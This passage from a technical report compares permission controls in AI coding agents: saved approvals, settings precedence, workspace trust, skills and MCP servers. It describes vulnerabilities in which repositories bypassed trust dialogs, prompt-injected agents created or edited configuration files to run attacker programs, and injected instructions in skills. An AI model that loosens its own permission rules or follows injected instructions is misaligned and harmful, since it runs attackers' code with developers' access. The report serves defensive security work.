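In two other cases, Codex may not apply the limits in a permission profile, so a reviewer who reads only the profile could be misled. A profile's list of allowed domains takes effect only if the separate `network_proxy` feature is on. If that feature is off and the profile enables the network, commands have unrestricted network access. Codex also ignores the default profile if any loaded configuration file contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, unless an administrator has restricted the choice of profiles.

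### How far a saved approval reaches

When a user permanently allows a command in Codex's terminal interface, Codex writes a rule to a file in the user's home directory. It loads that file for every project, so an approval given in a personal project also applies to an employer's code. Because of this and their effect on the sandbox, Codex's saved approvals are the broadest among the three tools in the table. Codex may also suggest a rule when it asks to leave the sandbox, and OpenAI advises users to check the suggested command prefix carefully.

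VS Code makes the choice more explicit. The user can approve the exact command, any command with the same prefix, or all terminal commands, and separately chooses whether the approval lasts for the session, for the workspace or always. Microsoft suggests that users who trust `uv`, a Python package manager, in a project could approve it for that workspace, while those who want tighter control could approve one exact command for one session. Since `uv` can also run Python programs, the workspace approval covers much more than package management.

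Copilot CLI saves most approvals for a particular location. But GitHub says that if a user permanently approves a web address, the tool adds the whole domain to a list that applies to every session. Permissions given as options when starting Copilot CLI last only for that session, so they suit a one-off task better than a saved rule does.

Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that even the "Manual permissions" level does not prompt for every action, because rules, saved approvals and decisions made while the agent runs can let calls through. When a prompt appears, Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* tells users to check the command, file or destination, then allow the call once or skip it. In Copilot sessions, users can't edit the command in a terminal prompt. To narrow it, they have to skip the call and tell the agent what to change.

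Like Claude Code, Codex can send approval requests to a reviewer model. The reviewer checks only actions that would already need approval, so a command that stays inside the sandbox runs without review. In tests in May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner found that this option applied to every tool in a session, so a user could not, for example, leave shell commands to the reviewer while personally approving email actions.

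### How quickly defaults change

On August 20, 2026, Codex version 0.149.0 removed an approval policy called `untrusted`. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex ran known read-only commands automatically under this policy and asked before running commands that could change something. With a writable workspace, the agent could edit files freely while the developer approved most commands. Crosley found no direct replacement. Under the `on-request` policy, Codex doesn't ask before running commands inside the sandbox, and with a read-only sandbox, it also asks before making edits. A team that wants to approve particular commands now has to write rules for them.

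Crosley tested the next release and found that Codex refused to start if a configuration file still contained the old value, `untrusted`. Refusing to start is safer than silently continuing under a different policy. Five days after the release, OpenAI's main page on approvals still recommended `untrusted` for some uses, and the sample configuration also lists it. Anyone who copied that setting into the new version would get an error.

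Codex 0.170.0, released on November 18, fixed a fault in which permission updates and child threads lost existing sandbox restrictions, according to OpenAI's release notes as reproduced in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Version 0.149.0 had fixed a related fault, in which resumed sessions silently used the current defaults instead of their saved permission profile. A correct settings file therefore does not establish what a particular session can do. Codex's `/status` command shows the active permissions.

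### Permissions in program code

Developers who build their own agents often use a framework, a library that runs the loop between the model and its tools. Anthropic's framework, the Claude Agent SDK, can use Claude Code's settings files. The program that starts the agent can also supply tool lists, choose the permission mode, add hooks and define a callback, a function that the framework calls when it needs a decision.

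The `canUseTool` callback, like a hook, can check more than a pattern can. For example, a company could let its agent change a customer's record only while that customer has an open support request. The callback would look up the request, then approve or refuse the call. For a task like this, code can come much closer to least privilege than a rule that always allows the tool.

However, the callback runs only if no earlier step has approved or denied the call. If a developer adds `Read` to the program's list of allowed tools and writes a callback to block reads from a folder of customer data, the list approves those reads first and the callback never runs. Anthropic recommends a PreToolUse hook for checks that must also cover automatically approved calls.

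The TypeScript version of the SDK warns about some of these mistakes. It prints a warning if the program selects `bypassPermissions`, or if it allows a whole tool by name while also supplying a callback. The warning doesn't cover allow rules in settings files, so a rule in a project's file can bypass the program's callback without any warning.

The program can also switch off the file. The SDK loads the project's settings by default, but if a developer lists the sources explicitly and leaves out `"project"`, none of that file's rules apply. A security reviewer could find a deny rule in the repository and reasonably assume it protects the agent, when a line elsewhere in the code has disabled it.

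In the SDK's tool lists, a single leading slash in a path always refers to the session's working directory, but not always in settings files. The program can also change the permission mode during a session, so the mode at startup may not apply later.

Settings files show only part of an SDK agent's permission policy. A reviewer therefore has to read the tool lists, the callback, the hooks and any code that changes the permission mode, along with the settings files and plugins that the program loads. Tests of the running program also matter more.

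OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangChain, another widely used framework, also put approval in code. In the TypeScript version of OpenAI's SDK, introduced in 2025, a developer could mark a tool as always needing approval or supply a function that decided for each call. If a call needed approval, the run paused, and the program could save the run's state and resume after a person responded. LangChain 1.0, released in October 2025, offered a component that paused before calls to chosen tools and let a person approve, edit or reject them. Tools missing from the component's list ran without approval, including any new tool a developer forgot to list. This was the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default.

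The edit option lets the reviewer correct a wrong recipient or file name without restarting the task. A program that can pause for hours can also wait for approval from someone other than the developer, such as a manager who signs off on payments.

Research systems rarely give users this much freedom. Of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only AgentSpec let users write arbitrary code as a policy. Eleven specified policies formally, for example in restricted languages that a machine can check for mistakes. Codex's command rules are somewhere in between. They are written in Starlark, which resembles Python, but they can't change files or have other side effects when Codex evaluates them.

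### Roles checked at installation

Most of the controls described so far act when an agent tries to do something. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, proposes checking an agent's definition before it reaches the coding tool. The paper's system, Rel(AI)Build, gives each agent one of five roles and rejects any definition that requests a tool its role doesn't allow.

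| Role | Intended work | File access | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readonly` | Exploration and review | Reading and searching | No |
| `scribe` | Documentation and scanning | Reading; writing to declared paths | No |
| `operations` | Git, builds and deployment | Reading and writing | Yes |
| `specialist` | Coding and analysis | Reading and writing | Yes |
| `orchestrator` | Coordinating other agents | Unrestricted | Yes |

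If someone defines a documentation agent as a `scribe` but includes the shell in its tool list, Rel(AI)Build treats the conflict between role and tools as a fatal error and does not install the agent. In an ordinary setup, a reviewer might overlook the extra tool among dozens of lines of instructions. The installer also checks each downloaded definition against a recorded hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and stops if they don't match.

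After installation, the system adds hooks that block commands associated with known supply-chain attacks, in which attackers tamper with software that others install. In Cursor, it sets the hook to block commands if the hook itself fails. The same blocklist applies to every role, including `orchestrator`.

The five roles are a coarse form of least privilege. They work well for agents that only read or write documentation, because those agents have no shell. An agent that fixes code needs the `specialist` role, which includes both file editing and the shell. The paper's pseudocode checks write paths only for the `scribe` role, so a `specialist` has no equivalent limit. The installer checks only that the requested tools fit the role, not whether the role is too powerful for the job.

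Some restrictions also remain instructions to the model. For instance, the agent that handles git is told not to change git's configuration, although the blocklist covers the most direct ways of doing so.

Madatha tested the system with 237 agent definitions and 45 deliberate violations. The system caught all 10 altered files, all 15 definitions with excessive tools and all 20 commands or paths that matched the blocklist. Madatha stresses that these tests used inputs designed to trigger the checks. The tests show that the checks work as written, but not how many real attacks or mistakes the system would stop.

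### Can settings move between tools?

No permission format works unchanged across the main coding tools. Rel(AI)Build comes closest by converting one agent definition into formats for Cursor, Claude Code, VS Code, Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro. In Madatha's test, all 237 definitions converted without format errors. The conversion guarantees only that each file states the intended permissions, not that the tool will enforce them.

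Claude Code rejects tools that are missing from an agent's list. Cursor has no such check on the agent file, so Rel(AI)Build relies partly on its own hook there. Madatha says that Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro do little or nothing to enforce permissions in an agent definition. However, OpenAI's documentation shows that Codex enforces limits outside the agent file, through its sandbox and command rules. A converter would need to write those settings to use them.

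The worked example for Claude Code in the previous section shows what a translation involves. That settings file allowed project scripts and edits in `src`, asked before `git push`, and blocked both the deployment script and reading `.env`. In Codex, the file limits could go in a permission profile:

```toml
default_permissions = "small-project"

[permissions.small-project.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"

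[permissions.small-project.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "read"
"src" = "write"
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

The `:minimal` entry lets commands read the system files that common tools need. The remaining entries make the project readable, let commands write in `src`, and block files whose names end in `.env`. The command limits go in a separate rules file:

```python
prefix_rule(pattern = ["git", "push"], decision = "prompt")
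prefix_rule(pattern = ["npm", "run", "deploy"], decision = "forbidden")
```

The two versions are not equivalent. The Codex version has no counterpart to Claude Code's allow rule for `npm run`, because Codex can already run project scripts inside the sandbox. Adding an `allow` rule for `npm run` in Codex would let those scripts run outside the sandbox and without the profile's file limits.

In Claude Code, the rule for `src` lets the agent edit files there without prompts, but it doesn't restrict a build script. In the Codex profile, the operating system applies the rule to the script too, so a build that saves its results in another folder will fail until the developer grants access to that folder or approves the command. The rule for `.env` is also stronger in Codex, because a sandboxed script can't open the file either.

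Developers copy agent configuration between projects. Madatha examined 10,008 public GitHub repositories and found that, after adjusting for forks (copies of whole projects), about 10% of the tracked configuration files were exact copies of files in other repositories. The sample included automated build workflows as well as agent files, so the figure doesn't measure copying of permission rules alone.

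Madatha found explicit permissions in only 31 of the 6,145 agent files (0.5%), compared with 33% of the build workflows. The agent figure is uncertain because the search depended on recognising several inconsistent formats and would have missed settings that developers keep outside the repository. Still, it suggests that teams mostly share instructions. When they switch tools, they can copy those instructions over as plain text, but they have to write and test the enforced limits again.

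## Who may write the rules, and whose rules win?

Claude Code can take rules from several people at once, including an administrator, a project's team, the developer and whoever starts the session. Anthropic ranks the places where they can write settings, and the table lists these from highest priority to lowest.

| Level | Location | Usual author | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed settings | A policy file, a device-management policy or Anthropic's admin console | An administrator | Every project on the machines or accounts covered |
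| Command line | The `--settings` option | Whoever starts the session | One session |
| Project local | `.claude/settings.local.json` | The developer, or Claude Code when it saves an approval | One project on one machine |
| Shared project | `.claude/settings.json` | The team, or whoever published the repository | Everyone with a copy of the project |
| User | `~/.claude/settings.json` | The developer | Every project on one machine |

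For a setting with a single value, such as the starting permission mode, Claude Code uses the value from the highest level that sets it. A project's file ranks above the developer's user settings, so it overrides them. For permission rules, however, Claude Code combines the lists from every level before it applies its deny-first order. If a developer's user settings deny a tool and the project's file allows it, Claude Code still blocks the tool.

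Any author can therefore tighten the rules, and nobody can cancel another author's deny rule from a settings file or the command line. An ask rule also overrides allow rules from other levels. If a team's file requires approval for `git push` and a developer answers "don't ask again", Claude Code saves an allow rule in the developer's local file but keeps asking. In VS Code, the developer can choose to save the answer in the project's shared file instead, which changes the rules for the whole team.

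Allow rules from different levels add up, so a managed list of approved commands doesn't stop a developer or a project from approving more. The managed setting `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` blocks those extra approvals. According to the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's documentation, it also stops users and projects from adding ask and deny rules, so an administrator who turns it on has to take over any restrictions that teams used to write themselves.

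### What an organisation can enforce

No other settings level can override a managed permission rule. A developer can't use the `--allowedTools` option to allow a tool that the organisation has denied, but can use `--disallowedTools` to block more tools. Administrators can also limit which hooks run, disable `bypassPermissions` mode, and stop Claude Code from starting until it has fetched the current policy.

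A policy applies only where the organisation delivers it. A cloud session runs on another machine, so a policy file on the developer's laptop has no effect there, and neither do the developer's user and local settings. A policy from the admin console can still reach the session. Someone whose user settings deny reading `.env` files loses that protection in the cloud unless the rule is also in the repository's shared file. A cloud session with several repositories ignores the permission rules in all of them, so the shared rule has no effect there.

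Applications that embed Claude Code can add managed policy. In May 2026, Anthropic said in its documentation that these additions could tighten an organisation's policy but not loosen it. By November, it said that they could include allow rules unless the administrator had reserved such rules for the organisation. An administrator who set up a policy in the spring might not know about the difference.

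Mods are the documented exception to deny rules: they are plugin code that can approve a call even when a rule denies it. By default, managed settings or a Team or Enterprise login prevents this. But a session that runs on an API key doesn't count as logged in, even if the login is stored on the same machine. A deny rule could therefore hold in a developer's normal session but fail in a script the developer runs with an API key.

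This exception applies only after someone installs the mod. But because of it, the same line in the same file gives developers who work alone a weaker guarantee than it gives companies. Solo developers can get the stronger guarantee by putting a managed settings file on their own machine.

### How a repository can grant itself access

Developers often download repositories written by strangers, and each repository can include a shared settings file. The file can allow commands its author wants to run and request access to folders outside the project. If Claude Code applied these settings immediately, the repository's author could use the developer's authority without the developer's consent. Deny rules don't carry this risk, because a hostile one can at worst stop the agent from working.

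Workspace trust separates the two. In November 2026, Anthropic described the process for an interactive session as follows:

1. The developer starts Claude Code in a folder, and it looks for an earlier trust decision about that folder.
2. If it finds none, it shows a dialog that lists the allow rules and additional directories the folder's settings would grant.
3. Until the developer accepts, the project's deny and ask rules apply, but its allow rules, additional directories and most of its environment variables do not.
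4. Once the developer accepts, the remaining settings take effect. MCP servers listed in the project's `.mcp.json` file have a separate approval prompt.
5. Claude Code remembers the decision for the whole repository, apart from any other repository nested inside it. In the user's home directory, it remembers the decision only for that session.

Claude Code ties the decision to a location, not to the contents of the settings file, so an allow rule added in a later update would presumably take effect without a new dialog. Teams should therefore review changes to this file as carefully as changes to code.

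The local settings file normally skips the trust step because the developer wrote it. A repository could include a file with the same name, so Claude Code uses git to check whether the file belongs to the repository. If it does, Claude Code doesn't apply its allow rules until the developer trusts the folder. Git can run a repository's own scripts, so Claude Code doesn't make this check until the developer has trusted the folder. In most folders, it doesn't apply the file's allow rules until then either.

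Some values never take effect from a project's files. Since version 2.1.257, a repository can't select `bypassPermissions` mode. It can't select `auto` either. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, if a project's files set `auto`, Claude Code ignores the value and uses its built-in default, not the mode in the developer's user settings. On Pro, Max and Team plans, that default is usually `auto`, so a developer who chose Manual mode for every project could still start in `auto` mode in a project that sets it. Starting the session with `--permission-mode default` avoids the problem.

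According to Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders*, a session connected to a code editor first checks the editor's trust setting for the workspace. Someone who trusted a folder just to edit its files may therefore have trusted it for the agent as well.

### Unattended runs

Claude Code never shows the trust dialog in scripted runs (`claude -p`) or Agent SDK sessions. It ignores the project's allow rules in these sessions unless someone has already trusted that exact folder or repository, not just a parent folder.

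Unattended sessions hold back allow rules but not MCP servers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten*, notes that these sessions load the project's servers without asking because nobody is there to answer. A local MCP server is the more immediate danger because it is a program that starts running straight away, while an allow rule does nothing until the model makes a matching call.

Anthropic advises developers to decide what may run before using `claude -p` in someone else's repository. The option `--setting-sources user` makes Claude Code ignore the project's settings and its `.mcp.json` file, but this also discards any useful deny rules in the project. The `--bare` option skips the project's hooks, plugins and servers but still applies its environment variables and some helper commands. Turning hooks off in user settings isn't enough, because project settings override user settings and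 can turn them back on.

Claude Code is stricter about background sessions than about `claude -p`. It exits with an error if a script tries to start a background session in an untrusted folder. Applying the same policy to `claude -p` would be safer but would probably break many existing scripts.

An invalid settings file is another risk in unattended runs. Settings files don't allow comments or trailing commas. In an interactive session, Claude Code reports the error and offers to fix the file. In a scripted run, it skips the file and continues, unless the file contains managed settings, so one misplaced comma could remove all of a project's deny rules from an overnight job. The command `claude doctor` shows what Claude Code rejected.

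The consequences are greatest in continuous integration, where machines automatically build and test proposed changes. In *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report from the security company Adversa AI, Utevsky found that Anthropic's official GitHub action automatically enabled a project's MCP servers. If a workflow ran the action on a stranger's proposed change, an MCP server defined in that change could read the credentials available to the job. Utevsky recommends running the agent only on reviewed code and keeping production credentials off the build machines.

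### When configuration took effect without consent

In several published vulnerabilities, settings took effect before the developer agreed to them. Each vulnerability has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of software flaws.

According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), a bug in Claude Code's trust dialog let a project run code before the user had accepted it. The user only had to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) describes a similar flaw, in which a repository's settings could send Claude Code's requests to an attacker's server before the trust prompt appeared. This could expose the user's API key.

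Utevsky lists a third case, CVE-2026-33068, from March 2026, in which a project could skip the trust dialog by selecting `bypassPermissions` mode. Anthropic fixed that flaw in version 2.1.53. Utevsky argues that each of the three fixes addressed only the reported setting, not the underlying practice of accepting powerful settings from a repository. The later change in version 2.1.257 supports this view, because until then a project could still select `bypassPermissions`.

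In two other cases, the agent could write the configuration itself. MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025) explains that Cursor required approval to edit certain sensitive files but not to create them. If a project had no MCP configuration yet, a prompt-injected agent could create one that ran an attacker's program. SecurityWeek credits the discovery to Aim Labs.

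Microsoft reveals less about the flaw in GitHub Copilot. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) calls it command injection and lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* traces it to Copilot's ability to change project files without approval, including VS Code's workspace settings. In both Cursor and Copilot, permission to edit the project included permission to edit files that control what the agent and its editor can do.

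Two advisories from October 2026 concern tools that didn't ask the user first, according to Cornelißen. JetBrains' Junie CLI could run code through the MCP configuration of an untrusted project. ZCode, from the Chinese company Z.ai, connected to every MCP server in a repository's configuration as soon as the user opened the workspace. These flaws appeared a year after Anthropic fixed a similar problem in Claude Code, so evidently not every vendor had learned from it.

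The table gives the severity of each flaw out of 10. The score for CVE-2025-59536 comes from INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), the score for CVE-2026-21852 from Checkmarx's *CVE-2026-21852*, and the others from MITRE and Cornelißen.

| Flaw | Product | Severity | Fixed in | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53773 | GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio | 7.8 (high) | Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14.12 | Microsoft published an advisory and a fix |
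| CVE-2025-54135 | Cursor | 8.6 (high) | 1.3.9 | Cursor confirmed the flaw in an advisory |
| CVE-2025-59536 | Claude Code | 8.8 (high) | 1.0.111 | Anthropic sent the fix through automatic updates |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Claude Code | 5.3 (medium) | 2.0.65 | Anthropic sent the fix through automatic updates |
| CVE-2026-111091 | Junie CLI | 7.8 (high) | 26.8.3 | JetBrains published an advisory with few details |
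| CVE-2026-88755 | ZCode | 7.8 (high) | Unclear | The advisory doesn't say whether versions after 3.11.2.6792 fix it |

The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of the Cursor and Copilot flaws when it assessed them in August 2025. But attackers do use project configuration against developers. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) cites a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects, and VS Code then ran a task from the project. Because these developers had agreed to trust the project, a working trust dialog would not have protected them. The paper also cites three malicious software packages that installed Claude Code hooks, which ran each time the developer reopened the project.

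### The dispute over TrustFall

For the TrustFall report, Utevsky tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI, and found that all four could start a project's MCP servers as soon as the user accepted a dialog to trust the folder. These servers ran outside any sandbox, with the user's full access. "Yes" was the default answer in every tool, so pressing Enter once accepted the dialog.

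Gemini CLI's dialog warned about the project's MCP servers and listed them by name, Cursor CLI's warned about them without listing them, and those in Claude Code and Copilot CLI didn't mention them. Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog warned that the project's MCP configuration could run code, and let users trust the folder with those servers turned off. Anthropic then replaced it with a general question about whether the user had created the project or trusted it.

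Claude Code had a separate approval step for MCP servers, but a project's own settings could approve them in advance. Utevsky contrasts this with `bypassPermissions` mode, which at the time triggered a second warning in red, with "No, exit" as the default answer. That mode lets the model use its tools freely, whereas a malicious server can act even if the model does nothing.

Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. Its security team said that a user who trusts a folder consents to the project's entire configuration, so the trust boundary is working as designed whatever runs afterwards. The team said the warnings differ because the two settings affect different parts of the system, and it described the extra dialog as an additional layer of defence. Utevsky accepts that Anthropic can draw the boundary there, but argues that users can't give informed consent if the dialog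 doesn't show what will run.

Anthropic's boundary is coherent, because a developer who lets an agent run an unfamiliar project's tests is already running a stranger's code. But Utevsky has the stronger case on the dialog. A person could reasonably trust a folder so they can read its code, without expecting a program to start immediately with access to the login keys on their machine. The older dialog shows that Anthropic could explain this in a sentence. But Utevsky's argument relies on the wording of the dialogs, not on a test of what users understood.

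Datadog's tests show why even a detailed dialog would be incomplete. In 2026, Codex added a second review for a project's hooks. Codex records a fingerprint of each hook's definition and doesn't run the hook until the user has approved that version. This improves on a single decision about the whole folder, because a changed definition needs a new approval. But the fingerprint doesn't cover the script that the definition refers to, and Datadog found that a project's MCP servers still started without a second review. In Claude Code, a project's environment variables could change which program ran when it called git at startup. Datadog points out that any program can give its own meaning to an environment variable, so no list of dangerous ones can be complete.

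Utevsky's main proposal is to stop project files from approving MCP servers or tool calls. That would remove this danger for Claude Code, but teams would lose the shared file, encouraged by Anthropic, that gives everyone the same permissions. Each developer would have to copy the team's allow rules into their own settings. That may take a small team a few minutes, but in a large company the rules would probably need to come from an administrator.

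In the meantime, Utevsky suggests using a managed settings file to lock the list of allowed actions. The file also needs `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, because otherwise Claude Code adds the project's allow rules to the managed list.

### What fuller dialogs and protected paths have changed

Claude Code's dialogs now show more than the one Utevsky criticised in May. By November, the startup dialog listed a project's allow rules and additional directories. If a developer moves a session to an untrusted folder, the dialog also lists the hooks and helper commands that the folder's settings would activate. These lists can help a careful developer notice a suspicious rule, but they help less when the rule looks harmless, as `Bash(git * main)` did in Anthropic's own sample settings.

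The separate prompt for MCP servers would address much of Utevsky's complaint, but only if a repository can't approve the servers in advance, as it could in the version Utevsky tested.

Protected paths address the kind of flaw found in Cursor and Copilot, where the agent could write its own configuration. They are especially important because Claude Code applies most permission changes during a session, so an agent that loosened its own rules could use the new access moments later. Anthropic's list of protected paths includes `.claude`, `.mcp.json` and the `.vscode` folder, which was central to the Copilot flaw as Wiz described it. It also includes files that control git, package managers and development containers.

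How well Claude Code guards a protected path depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, it asks before writing to the path. In `dontAsk` mode it refuses, in `auto` mode a reviewer model decides, and in `bypassPermissions` mode the write goes ahead. When Claude Code asks about a write to `.claude`, the developer can allow it to edit its own settings for the rest of the session. This saves time but removes most of the protection for that folder.

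The protection also doesn't cover every file that an approved script writes. Utevsky mentions a later attack called SymJack, in which a disguised file copy changed the same settings through a symbolic link after the user had trusted the folder.

As of September 2026, the list also leaves out the configuration folders of other agents, such as `.cursor` and `.codex`. In a mode that approves ordinary edits automatically, Claude Code could therefore change the MCP servers that Cursor or Codex will start in the same project. Developers who use several agents can block direct edits to those folders in every mode by adding rules such as `Edit(.cursor/**)` and `Edit(.codex/**)` to Claude Code's deny list.

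## What does installing a skill, a plugin or a tool server grant?

Developers often extend a coding agent with parts that strangers wrote. A skill gives the agent instructions for a kind of task, an MCP server gives it new tools, and a plugin can bundle both. The agent's process already runs with the developer's access to the machine. Installing one of these parts lets its author influence how the agent uses that access, but doesn't increase it. A local MCP server or a plugin's hook is also a program, which can run even if the model never chooses to call it.

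*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites crawls that found 15,082 skills in one marketplace in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later.

### What a skill file contains

A skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md and, often, scripts, reference documents and templates. SKILL.md begins with frontmatter, a short header of named fields, followed by instructions in ordinary text. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format for all agents that support it, requires only two fields: a name and a description of what the skill does and when to use it.

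At startup, a coding agent's model sees only the name and description of each installed skill. When a request seems to match a skill, the agent loads its full instructions, and it opens the scripts and other files only if the task needs them. The model therefore chooses a skill based on a description of at most 1,024 characters that the skill's author wrote.

One optional field, `allowed-tools`, concerns permissions. The specification defines it as a list of "pre-approved" tools, marks it as experimental and warns that support may vary between agents. The header of a skill that reports on a project's tests might look like this:

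```yaml
---
name: test-report
description: Runs the tests and summarises any failures. Use after changing code.
allowed-tools: Bash(npm test:*) Read
---
```

The last line lets the agent run the tests and read files without asking, but it doesn't limit the skill to those two actions. According to Pandey and colleagues, who cite Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code skips the permission prompts for the listed tools during the turn that invokes the skill and leaves every other tool available. If the skill's instructions also include uploading the summary to a website, the harness applies the developer's own rules and permission mode to the upload, as it would to any other call.

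A developer's deny rule should still block a tool that a skill pre-approves, because deny rules take precedence. Skill authors cannot use `allowed-tools` to block a tool.

A similar-looking list in an agent definition does limit which tools a subagent can use, so someone who reviews both kinds of file could easily mistake a skill's list for a limit too. The skill's list pre-approves tools, and that approval applies in every repository that installs the skill, including ones whose owners would not have granted it themselves.

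### What skills can do and what they declare

Pandey and colleagues measured how well skills' declarations match their contents. In July and August 2026, they examined 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, 3,947 from skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub. They left out the most popular skills, which already receive scrutiny, and those that almost nobody installs.

The researchers had a language model read every file in each skill and label the capabilities it found evidence for. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 for most listings and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the rest, then merged the 70 labels into eleven groups. They also had an agent use all but three of the skills in an isolated sandbox, and recorded the processes, tool calls and network traffic.

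| Capability inferred from the skill's files | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| Running shell commands | About 50% |
| Reading files | 35% |
| Writing files | 31% |
| Sending data over the network | 31% |
| Accessing credentials | 13% |
| At least one elevated capability | About 70% |

The researchers' scanner judged 5.4% of these listings malicious or suspicious. It flagged one in five of the 1,621 listings with the greatest exposure, a score for how far a skill's capabilities reach. A marketplace that screens only for malice would pass the rest. Some combinations of capabilities deserve a closer look even in a well-meant skill. For example, 397 listings could both access credentials and send data over the network, which could let a password leave the machine.

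Of the 6,061 listings with readable frontmatter, only 770 (12.7%) named any tools in `allowed-tools`. The researchers compared those tool lists with the inferred capabilities, but had to leave out access to credentials and environment variables because `allowed-tools` has no terms for them.

| Accuracy of the 770 lists | Listings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Left out something the skill could do | 457 | 59% |
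| Included something the skill didn't appear to need | 304 | 39% |
| Matched | 166 | 22% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 157 lists contained both errors. ClawHub authors filled in the field more often than skillsmp authors (17.7% of readable listings, against 9.9%), but 88% of their lists left something out, against 31% on skillsmp. So wider use of the field doesn't necessarily give users better information.

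The 59% that the researchers call "understated" are less of a problem than the word suggests. Leaving the shell off the list is the cautious choice, because the agent then keeps its usual checks on shell commands. The omission misleads only people who treat the list as a description of the skill, such as a marketplace reviewer. The 39% affect the developer more directly, because those lists remove prompts for tools that the skill doesn't seem to need.

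All of these figures depend on labels that a model produced under unpublished instructions. Metano Labs, which employs three of the paper's five authors, built the scanner, and no outside party has evaluated it. When the researchers scanned 89 listings again, they got the same threat verdict 84% of the time. They also read 140 supposedly harmless skills in full and found no missed threats, but that check tests the verdicts and gives little evidence about the capability labels behind the 59%. The sandbox runs offer some support for those labels. Of the declaring skills, 91 used at least one comparable capability when the agent ran them, and 54 of these used one that their author hadn't listed. However, most skills ran only once and without a control, so some of that activity may have come from the agent rather than the skill.

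The sample also isn't representative of either marketplace, because the researchers chose listings by popularity band and one publisher accounts for 266 of them. The broad finding that most authors leave the field blank is much more reliable than the exact error rates, since it doesn't require judging what a skill can do.

### Why the errors run the other way in phone apps

Studies of Android apps, browser extensions and Alexa's voice skills found that developers typically asked for more permissions than they needed. Agent skills tend to list too few, which Pandey and colleagues attribute to differences in enforcement. If a developer forgets to request the camera for an Android app, the camera feature fails and the developer soon notices, while requesting too much breaks nothing. If an agent skill's developer forgets to list the shell, the skill still works, perhaps after an extra prompt,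 so the developer is under no pressure to complete the list.

When skills declared any capabilities, their authors tended to list file reading unnecessarily and to omit shell commands and network access. Pandey and colleagues suggest that people over-request capabilities they can name concretely and overlook more diffuse ones.

Four proposals in the standard's own repository would add fields for credentials, environment access and the like. Careful authors could then declare more, but those who already ignore `allowed-tools` would have no more reason to fill in the new fields. If agents started to enforce the lists, authors would have to name everything their skills need, and the Android studies suggest that many would then ask for too much. That would still help people decide whether to install a skill, because they can spot an excessive request in advance but not an omission.

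### Proposals for enforcing limits on skills

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes an enforced manifest of this kind. The manifest lists permissions, such as `DELETE_FILE` or `READ_SOURCE_CODE`, and marks each as allowed, denied or subject to confirmation. While the agent works, SkillGuard translates each tool call into the permissions it requires and refuses any call that nobody has authorised. The user can approve a sensitive action once, approve it for the session or refuse it.

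The permissions a shell command needs are harder to determine, since it is hard to tell from a command's name what it will do. Before a command runs, SkillGuard uses a small model-driven agent to inspect it and any script it refers to, and to infer the permissions they need. This allows a deeper inspection of scripts than matching text patterns, but enforcement then depends partly on a model's judgement.

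The researchers checked their vocabulary against 1,260 real skills and found that it covered 99.93% of the things those skills touched, such as files, source code and web pages. They then tested SkillGuard with Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Codex CLI on skills that contained injected instructions. SkillGuard reduced the attack success rate from 35.3% to 20.7% when the instructions blended in with the rest of the skill, and from 36.7% to 18.0% when they were more obvious. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, except for a slight drop in Codex CLI, and used 24.7% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on average.

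Even with SkillGuard, about one in five attacks succeeded. Pan and colleagues conclude that some high-risk permissions need finer limits, such as a list of approved targets. For example, a skill that publishes reports needs network access, but an attacker who injects an instruction can use that access to send the report somewhere else.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines over-privilege separately for each request, because a permission that suits one request can exceed what another needs. A sensitive action, such as reading private data or running a command, is over-privileged if the user's prompt didn't authorise it or if the task would have succeeded without it. In the paper's example, a skill analyses a repository and can also send its report to an outside address. Sending the report is appropriate if the user asks for an analysis and a shared report, but over-privileged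 if the user asks only for a local summary of risky changes.

SkillScope applies this definition in four steps:

1. It maps the actions in a skill's instructions and code, and how they depend on one another.
2. It picks out sensitive actions that don't fit the skill's stated purpose.
3. It generates a range of user requests, checks whether each authorises the action, and reruns the skill with the action removed to see whether the task still succeeds.
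4. It rewrites the skill so that a confirmed action no longer happens by default and happens only when the task calls for it.

SkillScope confirmed that 6,590 of 68,312 real skills, just under 10%, were over-privileged. One was described as tracking a user's working sessions locally and drawing a chart, but it also instructed the agent to send the report, details of the machine and the user's command history to a recipient on the messaging service Telegram. On 200 hand-labelled skills, SkillScope's F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, was 94.53%. After SkillScope rewrote a set of skills, over-privileged actions occurred 88.56% less often, and the agents still completed every test task.

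This comes closer to least privilege than a fixed list, because the limit changes with the job. But SkillScope can test only the requests it generates, and it misses behaviour that is absent from the skill's files and never appears in a test run. It also puts the new limits inside the skill, so if the excess is in the written instructions rather than a script, the rewritten version presumably still relies on the model to follow the text.

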